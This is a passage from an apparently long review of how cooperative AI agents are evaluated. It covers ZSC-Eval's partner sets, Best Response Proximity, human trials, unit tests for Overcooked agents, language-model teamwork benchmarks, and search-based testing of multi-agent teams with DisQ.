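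Finally, clones are less varied than people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares games played by people with games played by clones in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The clones' games cover only part of the range seen in the human games. An agent can therefore do well with a clone and still fail with people who play in ways the clone doesn't.

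### How ZSC-Eval builds a test set

Wang and colleagues wanted test partners that are competent, varied and cheap to produce without human data. Their toolkit, ZSC-Eval, trains partners with different preferences and then picks a varied subset. In Overcooked it works like this:

1. The designer lists events that can happen in a game and possible weights for each. Picking up an onion, for example, can have a weight of −20, 0 or 10.
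2. The toolkit picks weights at random, with at most three of them different from zero, and adds them to the game's reward:

$$r_w(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is 1 if event $j$ happens and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight.

3. A candidate partner trains on this altered reward, alongside a teammate that receives only the ordinary reward. The teammate learns to work around the candidate's habits, so it approximates the candidate's best response. Wang and colleagues produced up to 194 candidates per layout and excluded any that could not deliver a soup even with this teammate.
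4. The toolkit selects a subset of candidates whose best responses differ as much as possible.
5. It adds earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners, which score about half as much with the same teammate, and trains approximate best responses for the final set.

The fourth step compares best responses because partners that look different may require the same thing from the agent. One chef may leave dishes on the left counter and another on the right, and the same routine may suit both. The toolkit describes each best response by a list $\theta_i$ of how often each event happens in its games. It then calculates the determinant of the matrix with entries $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$. For two partners this is

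$$\det K=|\theta_1|^2|\theta_2|^2-(\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2$$

Suppose the lists count only onions placed and soups delivered. If both best responses have the counts (6, 2), the determinant is 40 × 40 − 40² = 0, so the second partner adds nothing new. If one response only fills pots, with counts (6, 0), and the other only delivers, with counts (0, 2), the determinant is 36 × 4 − 0 = 144. There are too many subsets to check them all, so the toolkit samples subsets, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the one with the largest determinant it finds.

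Wang and colleagues tested each agent with 30 partners in two layouts and 20 in the rest. Each pair played 50 games, and the researchers repeated everything with five seeds.

### Best Response Proximity

Partners differ in skill, so a raw score can mean very different things. Delivering two soups with a clumsy partner may be excellent, while the same result with an expert may be terrible. Best Response Proximity divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's approximate best response:

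$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi)=\operatorname*{Aggr}_{i}\;\frac{J(\pi,\pi_i)}{J(\widehat{\mathrm{BR}}(\pi_i),\pi_i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_i$ is a test partner's policy, and "Aggr" stands for some kind of average over partners.

Suppose an agent scores 90 with a partner with whom the best response scores 100, and 10 with a partner with whom the best response scores 20. Its mean return is 50, and its mean proximity is 0.7, the average of 90/100 and 10/20. A second agent that scores 80 and 20 with the same partners also has a mean return of 50, but its mean proximity is 0.9 because it scores as well as the best response with the weaker partner.

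The measure's accuracy depends on the quality of the approximate best responses. If one of them is poorly trained, the denominator is too small and the agent looks better than it is. Small denominators also exaggerate noise. In the example, a difference of 10 points changes the ratio by 0.5 with the weak partner and by 0.1 with the strong one.

For robustness, the choice of average is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues use the inter-quartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. This makes the statistic more stable, but the failures are in the lowest quarter. If an agent has a proximity of 0 with four of 20 partners and 0.9 with the other 16, its plain mean is 0.72 and its inter-quartile mean is 0.9. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the inter-quartile range, but this leaves out the same results. Anyone who uses the measure to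 judge robustness should add the minimum or show the ratio for every partner.

### How the rankings compare

To check the toolkit, Wang and colleagues compared its rankings of five training methods with rankings from games with people in two layouts. Self-play and fictitious co-play (FCP) were introduced earlier. Of the other three, maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) rewards the training partners for behaving in varied ways, cooperative open-ended learning (COLE) keeps adding partners during training, and hidden-utility self-play (HSP) gives partners hidden preferences. In the table, rank 1 is best, and the last row for each layout gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means identical order.

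| Layout | Training method | Rank with people | Rank with ZSC-Eval | Rank with human proxy | Rank with self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | HSP | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | MEP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | FCP | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| | Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | *Correlation with people* | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | HSP | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
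| | MEP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | FCP | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| | Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | *Correlation with people* | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the methods rank quite differently across the older tests. COLE comes first and HSP fourth with self-play agents as partners, but the two swap places with human partners. With the human proxy as partner, MEP rises from third place to first.

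Wang and colleagues conclude that ZSC-Eval comes closest to evaluation with people. The table supports this, but not strongly. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval and the human proxy rank the methods in the same order, so ZSC-Eval's whole advantage over the proxy comes from one layout. Self-play also ranks last in every test, which leaves only four methods to sort. A random order of those four would reach a correlation of at least 0.9 one time in six.

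Across nine layouts and three population sizes, HSP ranked first in 13 of 27 comparisons and MEP in eight. Self-play came last in 22. HSP's lead warrants caution because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, HSP builds its training partners much as ZSC-Eval builds its test partners, by rewarding them for particular events. The two methods differ mainly in how they select partners and in the range of rewards they allow. An agent trained by HSP has therefore practised with partners very similar to those in the test, and Wang and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for this kind of overlap.

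It's hard to say how much the overlap matters. HSP also came first when paired with people in Counter Circuit, so the test alone doesn't explain its lead there. In Coordination Ring, it ranked one place higher with ZSC-Eval's partners than with people, but it ranked one place higher with the human proxy too. In a simulated football task where three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper, HSP had a proximity of 0.80, close to trajectory diversity training (0.81) and to FCP and MEP (both 0.78). A fairer test of HSP would use partners from an unrelated source.

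ZSC-Eval also found patterns that average returns tend to hide. The methods got a smaller share of the achievable score with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones, and larger training populations helped less with the experts. The Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages layouts barely separated the methods, while new layouts that required more frequent interaction or offered several recipes separated them much better.

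The toolkit's test set leaves out partners who have left the keyboard or are deliberately getting in the way, which matters a lot for robustness. They are missing because Wang and colleagues kept the game's own reward as part of the candidate partners' reward to prevent sabotage, and removed candidates that could not help deliver a soup. Testing an agent with such partners requires separate tests, such as hand-built unit tests.

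### Trials with people

Agents ultimately need to work well with people, but testing them with people is expensive and gives noisy results. Researchers must decide whether each person should play with one kind of agent or several. Carroll and colleagues paired each person with a single kind, which keeps one partner from influencing how a person plays with the next but makes it harder to separate differences between agents from differences in skill between people. Wang and colleagues had every participant play with seven agents in both layouts, 14 rounds in all. This allows agents to be compared using the same person's results, but players improve as they go, so the researchers randomised the order of agents and layouts. They also hid the names of the methods and identified the agents by colour.

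Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university platform and kept 145 valid results. Participants were aged 18 to 35, and about half had played the original video game. They earned a bonus for reaching 160 points with an agent. This group probably cooperates better than the general public would, so the results may overstate how well the agents work with partners who are confused or not really trying.

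It also matters who plays which chef. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, always put the person on the left in Forced Coordination and on the right in Asymmetric Advantages, so their scores on these layouts cover only one of the agent's two possible roles.

Even a large trial is unlikely to catch rare failures. With 145 participants, each agent plays 145 games per layout. Suppose some unlucky arrangement of chefs and dishes makes the agent freeze in one game out of 500. The probability that this never happens in the trial is

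$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{145}\approx 0.75$$

If the rare situation does come up in a trial, it adds one low score to 145 already noisy ones and may go unnoticed. An agent deployed in ten thousand homes would run into the same situation every day. Trials with people are good for comparing typical performance and can reveal common problems that no simulated partner would cause, but they can't rule out unusual problems.

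### When people's ratings and the score disagree

Researchers can also ask people what they thought of the agent. In a 2021 Hanabi study with learned and rule-based agents, Siu and colleagues found evidence that people do not necessarily prefer the teammate with which they score higher. An other-play agent, for instance, did very well with other programs, but people rated it poorly.

In a 2025 follow-up by Siu and colleagues, 241 participants played Hanabi with some of the agents from the cross-play tests and rated them on measures including preference, trust and predictability. The human-AI team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked the agent. Siu and colleagues found this striking because Hanabi players can hardly communicate, so they have little besides the team's performance to judge a partner by. The agent's success with other programs predicted people's preferences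 better, as did the variety of its actions and how often it made obviously good moves or obviously bad ones, such as discarding a card it already knew it could play.

The number of participants is large, but they rated only eight agents, one of which moved at random. Correlations between a property of an agent and its ratings are based on those eight, so choosing different agents could easily change the exact order of the predictors.

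In Overcooked, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that people's rankings of the agents generally agreed with the scores. This is to be expected, because the instructions asked participants to rank the agents by their performance and the screen showed the score during the game. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team, based on three studies with 409 participants. In one of them, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a trained one, so the ratings of the agents can be compared with those of a human partner.

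McDonald and Gonzalez tried to separate the effect of the score from other reasons people like a partner in Overcooked. In their first experiment, 59 people compared two agents in short rounds, and their preferences mostly followed the score. In the second, 116 people played with three versions of the same agent. One let the player encourage or discourage certain behaviours, such as delivering dishes. Another displayed these settings but did not let the player change them, and the third hid them. With the score held constant in the analysis, people rated the adjustable partner higher than the one with hidden settings, by about 1.6 steps on a 21-step scale for effectiveness and 1.4 for enjoyment. Each additional point of score, which in the first experiment meant one more dish, was worth a similar amount, about 1.2 steps.

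At the end, participants chose which partner to play with, and the analysis predicts that most would choose the adjustable one. In three of the five layouts, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value a predictable partner and will give up some of the score for it. The players may also not have known which settings were best, because they had played only three rounds with the adjustable partner in a given layout and there were nine combinations of settings to try.

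## Unit tests for unusual partners and situations

Rare failures barely affect an average score. Suppose that an awkward situation comes up in a game with probability $p$. The expected return is then

$$J=(1-p)\,J_{\text{normal}}+p\,J_{\text{rare}}$$

where $J_{\text{normal}}$ is the expected return in games without the situation and $J_{\text{rare}}$ the expected return in games with it. An agent that scores 180 in normal games and nothing in one game out of 100 averages 178.2, so the failure costs it less than a tenth of a soup. A second agent with the same weakness but a slightly faster routine, worth 185 points in normal games, averages 183. It would rank above an agent that scores 180 every time.

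Knott and colleagues argue that average reward is a poor measure of robustness, and that trials with people are too small to solve the problem. The people who played with their agents in early experiments also differed so much that only a huge sample would have given clear results.

Good average scores can hide weaknesses in other fields too. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a comparison of controllers for walking robots. A very simple controller that ignored its sensors did about as well on the usual benchmarks as controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When the sensors were noisy, the trained controllers performed much worse, while the simple one kept working.

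Programmers have a similar problem, since a faulty program often gives the right output for almost every input. They deal with it by writing unit tests, which run the program on one specific input and compare the output with the right answer. For a function that sorts lists, the inputs might include an empty list and a list whose items are all equal. Knott and colleagues propose testing agents in the same way, by putting the agent directly into the unusual situation and checking what it does, so it no longer matters how small $p$ is.

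### Writing the tests

In the kitchen, an agent can have trouble with an unusual state or an unusual partner, and Knott and colleagues look for difficult cases of both. They write the tests in four steps:

1. List situations that differ in kind. The kitchen may contain a finished soup that nobody has delivered, or the agent may be holding something useless. The partner may be an expert, a beginner, someone who likes delivering soups or someone who has stopped playing for a while.
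2. Turn each situation into one or two concrete cases in which the right response would be obvious to a person with enough time to plan. The case, the response and a time limit together make up a test.
3. Create several versions of each test by moving the chefs and the objects on the counters.
4. Train some agents, watch them play and play with them, deliberately doing things that people seldom do. Any new kind of situation that a robust agent should handle goes back to the second step.

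The third step is less common in ordinary software testing, where one or two inputs per case are usually enough. A neural network may pick up an onion from one counter but not from the next, so a single version of the test could pass or fail by luck.

Knott and colleagues developed this method on the original kitchens. They then designed four new kitchens and wrote a fresh suite for them, in case the method suited only the kitchens on which they had developed it. The suite has ten kinds of test:

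| Category | Situation | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| State | The agent is in an unlikely place | Carry on as normal |
| State | The counters hold an unusual number of objects | Carry on as normal |
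| Partner | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Partner | Both chefs hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Partner, with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

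The paper calls the last two categories "agent robustness" and "agent robustness with memory", where "agent" means the partner.

### One test from each category

In one of the state tests, the partner is already holding a dish and the left-hand pot needs an onion. The agent is in the best position to fetch the onion, so it should do that whatever the partner is like. If the partner's hands were empty, one player would have to fetch a dish and the other an onion. The result would then be less clear, because the agent's best choice would depend on which task the partner preferred.

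In one of the partner tests, the agent is standing in the way of the stubborn chef, who keeps trying to deliver its soup. The agent can pass without remembering anything, because stepping aside is a sensible response to several kinds of partner.

In one of the memory tests, somebody needs to deliver a soup and the partner is away from the keyboard. The agent can conclude that it must pick up and deliver the soup alone only after the partner has stayed still for several timesteps.

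However, an agent can pass some of these tests with almost no memory. Knott and colleagues tested a planning program that uses the game's history only to make random moves when it has been stuck for a while. It passed 75% of the memory tests, more than any of the trained agents, which did have a memory. An agent that always does the most urgent job itself doesn't need to notice that its partner has gone, so a pass shows that the agent coped without its partner, but not that it noticed the partner was gone.

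### A partner that plans

The planning program was originally meant as a training partner. A behavioural clone resembles people only in situations similar to those in the recordings. When a mistake takes it outside those situations, it makes more mistakes, which take it even further from the recordings. At that point, an agent training with the clone is practising with a partner that doesn't behave like a person.

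Knott and colleagues wanted a human model that would behave sensibly everywhere, so they wrote one by hand. They call it a Theory of Mind agent, because it reasons about what its partner is trying to do. At each timestep it works roughly like this:

1. It lists the tasks that need doing, such as putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup, in order of priority.
2. It may guess what its partner is doing. If the partner is carrying something useful, or there is a useful object within the 180 degrees in front of the partner, the planner assumes that the partner will do the corresponding task and crosses it off the list.
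3. It picks a task for itself. Sometimes it simply takes the most urgent one. Otherwise it looks for the cheapest way for both chefs to complete the first few tasks together and does its own share.
4. It chooses a move that takes it towards its goal.

Adjustable settings make the planner more or less like a person. It can pause at any timestep, because people can't press keys fast enough to move every time, and it can stop to think after finishing part of a task. Another setting controls how often it steps back after bumping into its partner. The planner also takes detours, following a Boltzmann rule, which usually has the form

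$$P(a)\propto e^{-\beta c(a)}$$

Here $c(a)$ is the length in steps of the route that begins with move $a$, and $\beta$ controls how reliably the planner picks the shortest route. With $\beta=0$, it moves at random. With $\beta=1$, a move that makes the route two steps longer is about 0.14 times as likely as the best move. With $\beta=20$, the highest value Knott and colleagues used, the planner practically always takes the shortest route.

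Knott and colleagues fitted these settings to recorded human games. The fitted probability of pausing was 0.6 on average, close to the 58% of idle actions that Mahlau and colleagues counted in the standard human dataset. They also tried the planner with settings that made it as capable as possible, to check that the unit tests were reasonable. The table shows both versions and the best clones, one for each kitchen:

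| Policy | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Average validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | not given |
| Planner, fitted to human games | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Best behavioural clones | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The last column gives the average reward with a set of 20 test partners. The fitted planner and the clones differ by 6 points, less than a third of the reward for one soup, but the planner passed almost four times as many of the state tests. This is probably the paper's clearest evidence that average reward does not measure robustness, although neither the planner nor the clones were trained with reinforcement learning.

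The scores of the most capable version of the planner show that a sensible program can pass most of the tests. The fitted version is a measure of how a slower, more human-like player does under the same time limits. It did almost as well on the state tests but clearly worse in the other two categories, perhaps because it paused so often.

### Four kitchens and three proposals

The four new kitchens vary in difficulty. Bottleneck has a narrow corridor that fits only one chef at a time. Room is a large empty space where cooking is fairly easy. In Center Objects, the most efficient route runs through the middle, but usually only one chef can use it. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach, and the main difficulty is getting around them to fetch things.

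Knott and colleagues used these kitchens to test three proposals for making agents more robust. The first replaces the clone with the planner as a training partner. The second picks a partner at random from a population for each training game. The third, which they call "diverse starts", aims to improve state coverage by beginning each training game in a state taken from a recorded game between two people. They acknowledged that a game between a person and an agent may lead to different states from a game between two people.

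All the agents were recurrent neural networks trained with PPO. Recurrent networks carry information from one timestep to the next, which gives an agent a chance to work out during the game what kind of partner it has. Knott and colleagues trained each type of agent with five random seeds, and each run took between 16 and 48 hours.

They then ran every unit test 50 times with each agent and recorded the proportion of successes. With 50 runs, the standard error of one test's success rate is at most about 7 percentage points, and averaging over tests and seeds reduces it further. They also measured each agent's validation reward by pairing it with 20 held-out partners and averaging its scores. Ten were clones trained on a separate half of the human recordings, and ten were planners with hand-picked settings that did not appear in training.

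### Five hypotheses

The main hypothesis was that the unit tests and the validation reward would often point in different directions. Averaged over the four kitchens, the results were as follows:

| Change in training | Unit tests | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from human games instead of the standard start | Better in almost every comparison | Same or worse |
| One planner as partner instead of one clone | Better on state tests, similar or worse on the rest | Almost the same |
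| 20 clones instead of one | Better | Better |
| 20 planners instead of one | Same or worse | Same or worse |
| 10 clones and 10 planners instead of 20 clones | About the same | Better |

The measures agree about the two changes in population size and disagree about the other three, which supports the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is modest, because two measures can disagree without either being very useful. The experiment doesn't show which one better predicts how well an agent will work with real users.

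As Knott and colleagues expected, starting from human games helped agents deal with unusual states. It mostly helped with unusual partners too. The main exception was Center Pots, where agents that trained with the planner did worse on the partner tests when they started from human games. Knott and colleagues compare the loss of validation reward with a known effect in image recognition, where classifiers that resist deliberately misleading images tend to be less accurate on ordinary ones. One possible reason for the loss is that agents that practice in unusual states spend less time in the ordinary states that make up most validation games. Gessler and colleagues later took starting states from the agents' own games and found almost no such loss, but they tested the agents with each other and not with human models.

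The two published versions of the study differ on when this loss occurs. According to the full paper, the validation reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. According to the shorter conference version by Knott and colleagues, it stayed the same with a single training partner and fell with a population of 20. In both versions, the test scores rose without a matching rise in reward.

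The third hypothesis was that agents would cope better with unusual states if they trained with a planner instead of a clone, because the planner behaves sensibly in more of them. This was true only with the standard start. When both kinds of agent started from states in human games, the advantage disappeared on average. A slight advantage remained in Center Objects and Room, but the planner-trained agent did worse in Bottleneck. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planner mainly leads the agent into new states, which the starts from human games already provide. If recordings of human games are available, using them as starting states is much less work than writing a planner.

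Training with a population of partners was expected to make agents more robust, especially to unusual partners, and it did when the partners were clones. This is impressive because the clones in a population had all learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random seeds, while the single clone used for comparison was the best of the 20.

Training with a population of planners usually made no difference or did harm. Knott and colleagues suggest that the planners were so varied that the agent couldn't learn to play with all of them. To check, they trained a separate agent with each of the 20 planners in Counter Circuit, one of the original kitchens. Test scores and rewards varied widely across planners, which they take as support for their explanation.

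Another explanation also fits this result. The single planner had the settings that best matched human play, while the planners in the population had settings chosen by hand for variety. Going from one planner to 20 therefore changed the quality of the partners as well as their number. If some of the hand-picked planners were bad training partners, they could have lowered the results. Results also improved slowly on every measure as the population grew, up to 500 planners, which would be unexpected if too much variety were the main problem. A fairer comparison would be between the agent trained with the population and the average of 20 agents, each trained with one member of that population in the same kitchens.

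Choosing the planners' settings at random generally worked better than hand-picking them for variety. But in Bottleneck, the hand-picked planners gave clearly better results on validation reward and the memory tests.

The last hypothesis was that a mixture of clones and planners would work better than either alone. The mixture beat the planners, but on the unit tests it was only about as good as a population of clones. It did much better than the clones on validation reward, probably because the validation partners were also half clones and half planners. That improvement came entirely from Bottleneck, one of the four kitchens. An experimenter who looked only at validation reward would have chosen the mixture with some confidence, despite this limited evidence.

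None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the unit tests. The fitted planner scored much higher on the state and partner tests, even though it paused more than half the time. The planner chooses its tasks from whatever state it is in, so unusual states cause it little trouble, but someone has to write its list of tasks for every new game. Learned agents don't need that list, but the test scores give a rough idea of how much robustness they lose without it.

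### Limits of the suite

Knott and colleagues discarded situations where the right response was unclear. They say these were fairly rare and the remaining tests were hard enough for the agents they had. But cooperation is often difficult in ambiguous situations. When two chefs meet in a corridor, for example, either could give way, so a test suite that requires one obviously right answer leaves out many cases where partners follow conflicting conventions. As one remedy, Knott and colleagues propose accepting any of several reasonable responses.

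The suite's designers point out that a perfect score would not prove that an agent is robust. The suite covers only situations that they thought of or came across while playing with trained agents, and they expect the list to keep growing. Software can also search for new cases automatically. Developers could train their agents specifically for the published cases, and the scores would then overstate how well the agents handle other situations.

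A score between 0 and 100% is also hard to interpret, because an average over tests ignores how often each situation arises and how much damage a failure would do. An agent that fails to put down a useless onion loses a few seconds, but one that stands still whenever its partner does may not deliver any soup for the rest of the game. Results for each kind of test would be more useful than the average for deciding whether an agent is ready for a particular use.

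The evidence that the tests capture reasonable behaviour is somewhat circular, because it comes from the planner's high scores and the same team wrote both the planner and the tests. The team may have built the same ideas about good cooking into both. Scores from people playing the same tests under the same time limits would be a better check, but the paper doesn't report any. People may fail a test within the time limit even if the right response would be obvious to them with time to plan.

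Knott and colleagues describe their conclusions about the training methods as preliminary, which seems right given the exceptions in individual kitchens and the unexplained results with planners. Their evidence that tests and rewards can conflict is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any one training method being the best.

### Later tests

Scores for newer reinforcement learning agents on this suite are hard to find. A master's thesis by Ruhdorfer uses tests adapted from it as one of several ways to evaluate Overcooked agents. Other work, such as *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), cites the suite's paper only in passing when introducing the game. Papers on newer training methods still tend to report average returns. Zhang and colleagues report them for cross-play and for games with human proxies, while *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill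 Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses self-play agents, human proxies and a trial with people. The 65% ceiling therefore applies to agents from 2021, and it isn't clear how much better current ones would do.

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) also tests Overcooked agents in altered starting states, with objects added to the counters. A program chooses the objects predicted to do the most harm. However, a single agent controls both chefs, so these tests don't involve unfamiliar partners.

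Hand-written tests have had more influence on work with language models. Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, name Knott and colleagues' tests as their inspiration. They picked 66 difficult situations by hand, 25 from Overcooked, 28 from Hanabi and 13 from two games in which a pair of players chases or flees from an opponent. They wrote three multiple-choice questions for each, one about the surroundings, one about the partner's intentions or needs, and one about the best next action. In one Overcooked example, a chef is about to put the third onion in the pot, and the model has to work out what the other chef should do.

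The separate questions help show why a model chooses badly. It may have misread the kitchen, misjudged its partner or drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct picture of both. The models that Agashe and colleagues tested were best at questions about the surroundings, and most did badly when asked for the best next action, in some cases worse than random guessing. Those models are now several generations old, so the method is more interesting than the scores. Agashe and colleagues, like Knott and colleagues, removed every ambiguous case. A question also tests only one decision, whereas an agent in the kitchen must carry out its decision while the partner keeps moving.

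*Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) takes a step towards including ambiguous cases. It extends Overcooked to 22 layouts for language-model agents and adds expert-designed situations where two chefs' paths conflict. In some the agent should adapt, in others its partner should, and the rest are labelled "both-ok", which suggests that either solution counts as correct.

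An agent can also score low on the kitchen tests because it lacks a basic skill, which can look like a lack of robustness. For example, an agent that never learned to deliver soup will fail to deliver the one on the counter. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a suite of 240 tasks, each run in three versions. A language model first works alone with all the necessary information, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and finally with a scripted teammate that causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score.

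The 18 models that Wu and colleagues tested scored 20 to 47 points lower with the difficult teammate than in the ordinary team. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, fell from 97.9 to 76.5 out of 100. Models with almost the same general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. Wu and colleagues also keep 80 of the tasks private to check whether a developer has tuned a model to the public ones. The kitchen suite could likewise run each test with a cooperative partner first, to check whether the agent has the necessary skill, and keep some kitchens unpublished, to check whether it has merely learned the published tests.

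## Searching automatically for situations in which a team fails

In search-based testing, a program looks for failures that people writing tests by hand did not think of. It runs the team from many starting situations, keeps those in which the team does badly, and tries variations on them. Software engineers first used the method on ordinary programs and later on single reinforcement learning agents, but few tools exist for teams.

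### Testing as an optimisation problem

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a test case $\tau$ as a starting state, such as the positions of the agents and their targets. The team plays one episode from that state, and the test fails if the total reward $R(\tau)$ is below a threshold $\theta$.

The threshold comes from the team's own usual performance. The tester lets the team play from random starting states, calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, and sets

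$$\theta=\mu-k\sigma$$

where a larger $k$ restricts failures to more serious cases. For a team that averages 180 points with a standard deviation of 20, $k=2$ puts the threshold at 140. Another option is the 5th percentile of the rewards, which makes random testing fail about 5% of the time in every task and so gives search methods a common baseline. However, a percentile labels one game in 20 as a failure no matter how good the team is. It can show which search method finds a team's worst games, but not which of two teams is more robust.

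The search then looks for the starting state with the lowest reward:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_{\tau}R(\tau)$$

Random search simply draws new starting states. A genetic algorithm builds on what it has already found. In Gross and colleagues' version, it works like this:

1. Draw 200 random starting states and play an episode from each.
2. Pick the two with the lowest rewards as parents.
3. Create 200 new starting states by taking each coordinate from one parent or the other, with a 10% chance of a small random change.
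4. Play these and repeat.

Guided search helps only if similar starting states lead to similar rewards, and the search itself takes time. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which introduced a genetic search for single agents, notes that random testing may do better in simple environments with fast simulations, because it can run many more episodes in the same time.

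### Teammates with different expectations

Gross and colleagues try to save simulation time by skipping starting states that look harmless. Their method, DisQ (short for "Disagreeing Q-values"), works with agents trained by Q-learning. For each action, the agent's network estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action now and the action it estimates to be best at every later step. This estimate is the action's Q-value, and the highest Q-value in a state is the agent's estimate of the state's value.

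Agents trained on one shared reward should value a state about equally. If one agent's highest Q-value is 100 and the other's is 20, at least one estimate is probably far off, and the state is worth testing. For any number of agents, DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\left|\max_{a}Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_{a}Q_j(o_j,a)\right|$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes in state $s$. In the example, $D(s)=80$. A third agent with an estimate of 100 would raise $D(s)$ to 160.

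A state has a "Q-value gap" if $D(s)$ is above a threshold $\lambda$. Gross and colleagues set $\lambda$ by playing 25 episodes from random starting states and taking the 0.9 quantile of $D$, so about one starting state in ten should have a gap. The threshold is rough because it uses only 25 episodes, and in their check the actual share of starting states with a gap mostly fell between 4% and 25%.

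Random search with DisQ simulates only the starting states that have a gap. The genetic version gives states without a gap the worst possible fitness, which keeps them from becoming parents. Neither version needs to simulate a state to check it for a gap, because calculating $D(s)$ takes a single pass through each agent's network.

### What DisQ found

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four tasks:

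- In Simple Spread, two to six agents have to cover as many landmarks without colliding.
- In Speaker Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the goal but cannot move, and has to direct the other one there.
- In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid.
- In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals the knight.

The agents were trained either centrally, with one network shared by all agents, or decentrally, with a separate network for each. Every search method was limited to 1,000 episodes, with 25 repetitions. The table gives the percentage of simulated episodes that failed by the 5th-percentile criterion. The random baseline is above 5% in some rows because many episodes there have the same reward.

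| Task (agents) | Training | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener (2) | Centralised | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| | Decentralised | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread (2) | Centralised | 5.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| | Decentralised | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread (3) | Centralised | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| | Decentralised | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
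| Simple Spread (4) | Centralised | 5.0 | 7.0 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| | Decentralised | 5.0 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Simple Spread (5) | Centralised | 5.0 | 6.8 | 19.2 | 22.0 |
| | Decentralised | 5.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
| Simple Spread (6) | Centralised | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| | Decentralised | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Coin Collector (2) | Centralised | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| | Decentralised | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
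| Knight Wizard Zombies (2) | Centralised | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| | Decentralised | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

Compared with random testing, genetic DisQ had its largest effect on the failure rate in centralised Simple Spread with four agents, where the rate was 26.4% with genetic DisQ and 5% with random testing, an odds ratio of 6.8. Plain genetic search reached an odds ratio of 7.1, so DisQ itself added nothing there. DisQ helped most in Speaker Listener, where adding it to either random or genetic search more than doubled the failure rate. With decentralised training, the average reward in genetic DisQ's tests was also 57% worse than in random testing.

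Adding DisQ to random search raised the failure rate in 12 of the 16 configurations, ten of them significantly. Adding it to genetic search raised the rate in only eight. Genetic search without DisQ found more failures in total in every configuration, because the starting states that DisQ skipped still counted toward its budget, and it simulated only 11% to 39% of the episodes. DisQ is therefore useful when simulation is slow, but with a fast simulator a tester may do better to simulate every episode.

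No method made a practical difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward, against 7% in two-agent Simple Spread, so searching over them can do little to lower the reward. DisQ also needs well-trained agents. In decentralised Simple Spread, plain genetic search found lower rewards than genetic DisQ until the agents had trained for about 8,000 steps. With half-trained centralised agents, random DisQ found fewer failures than random testing.

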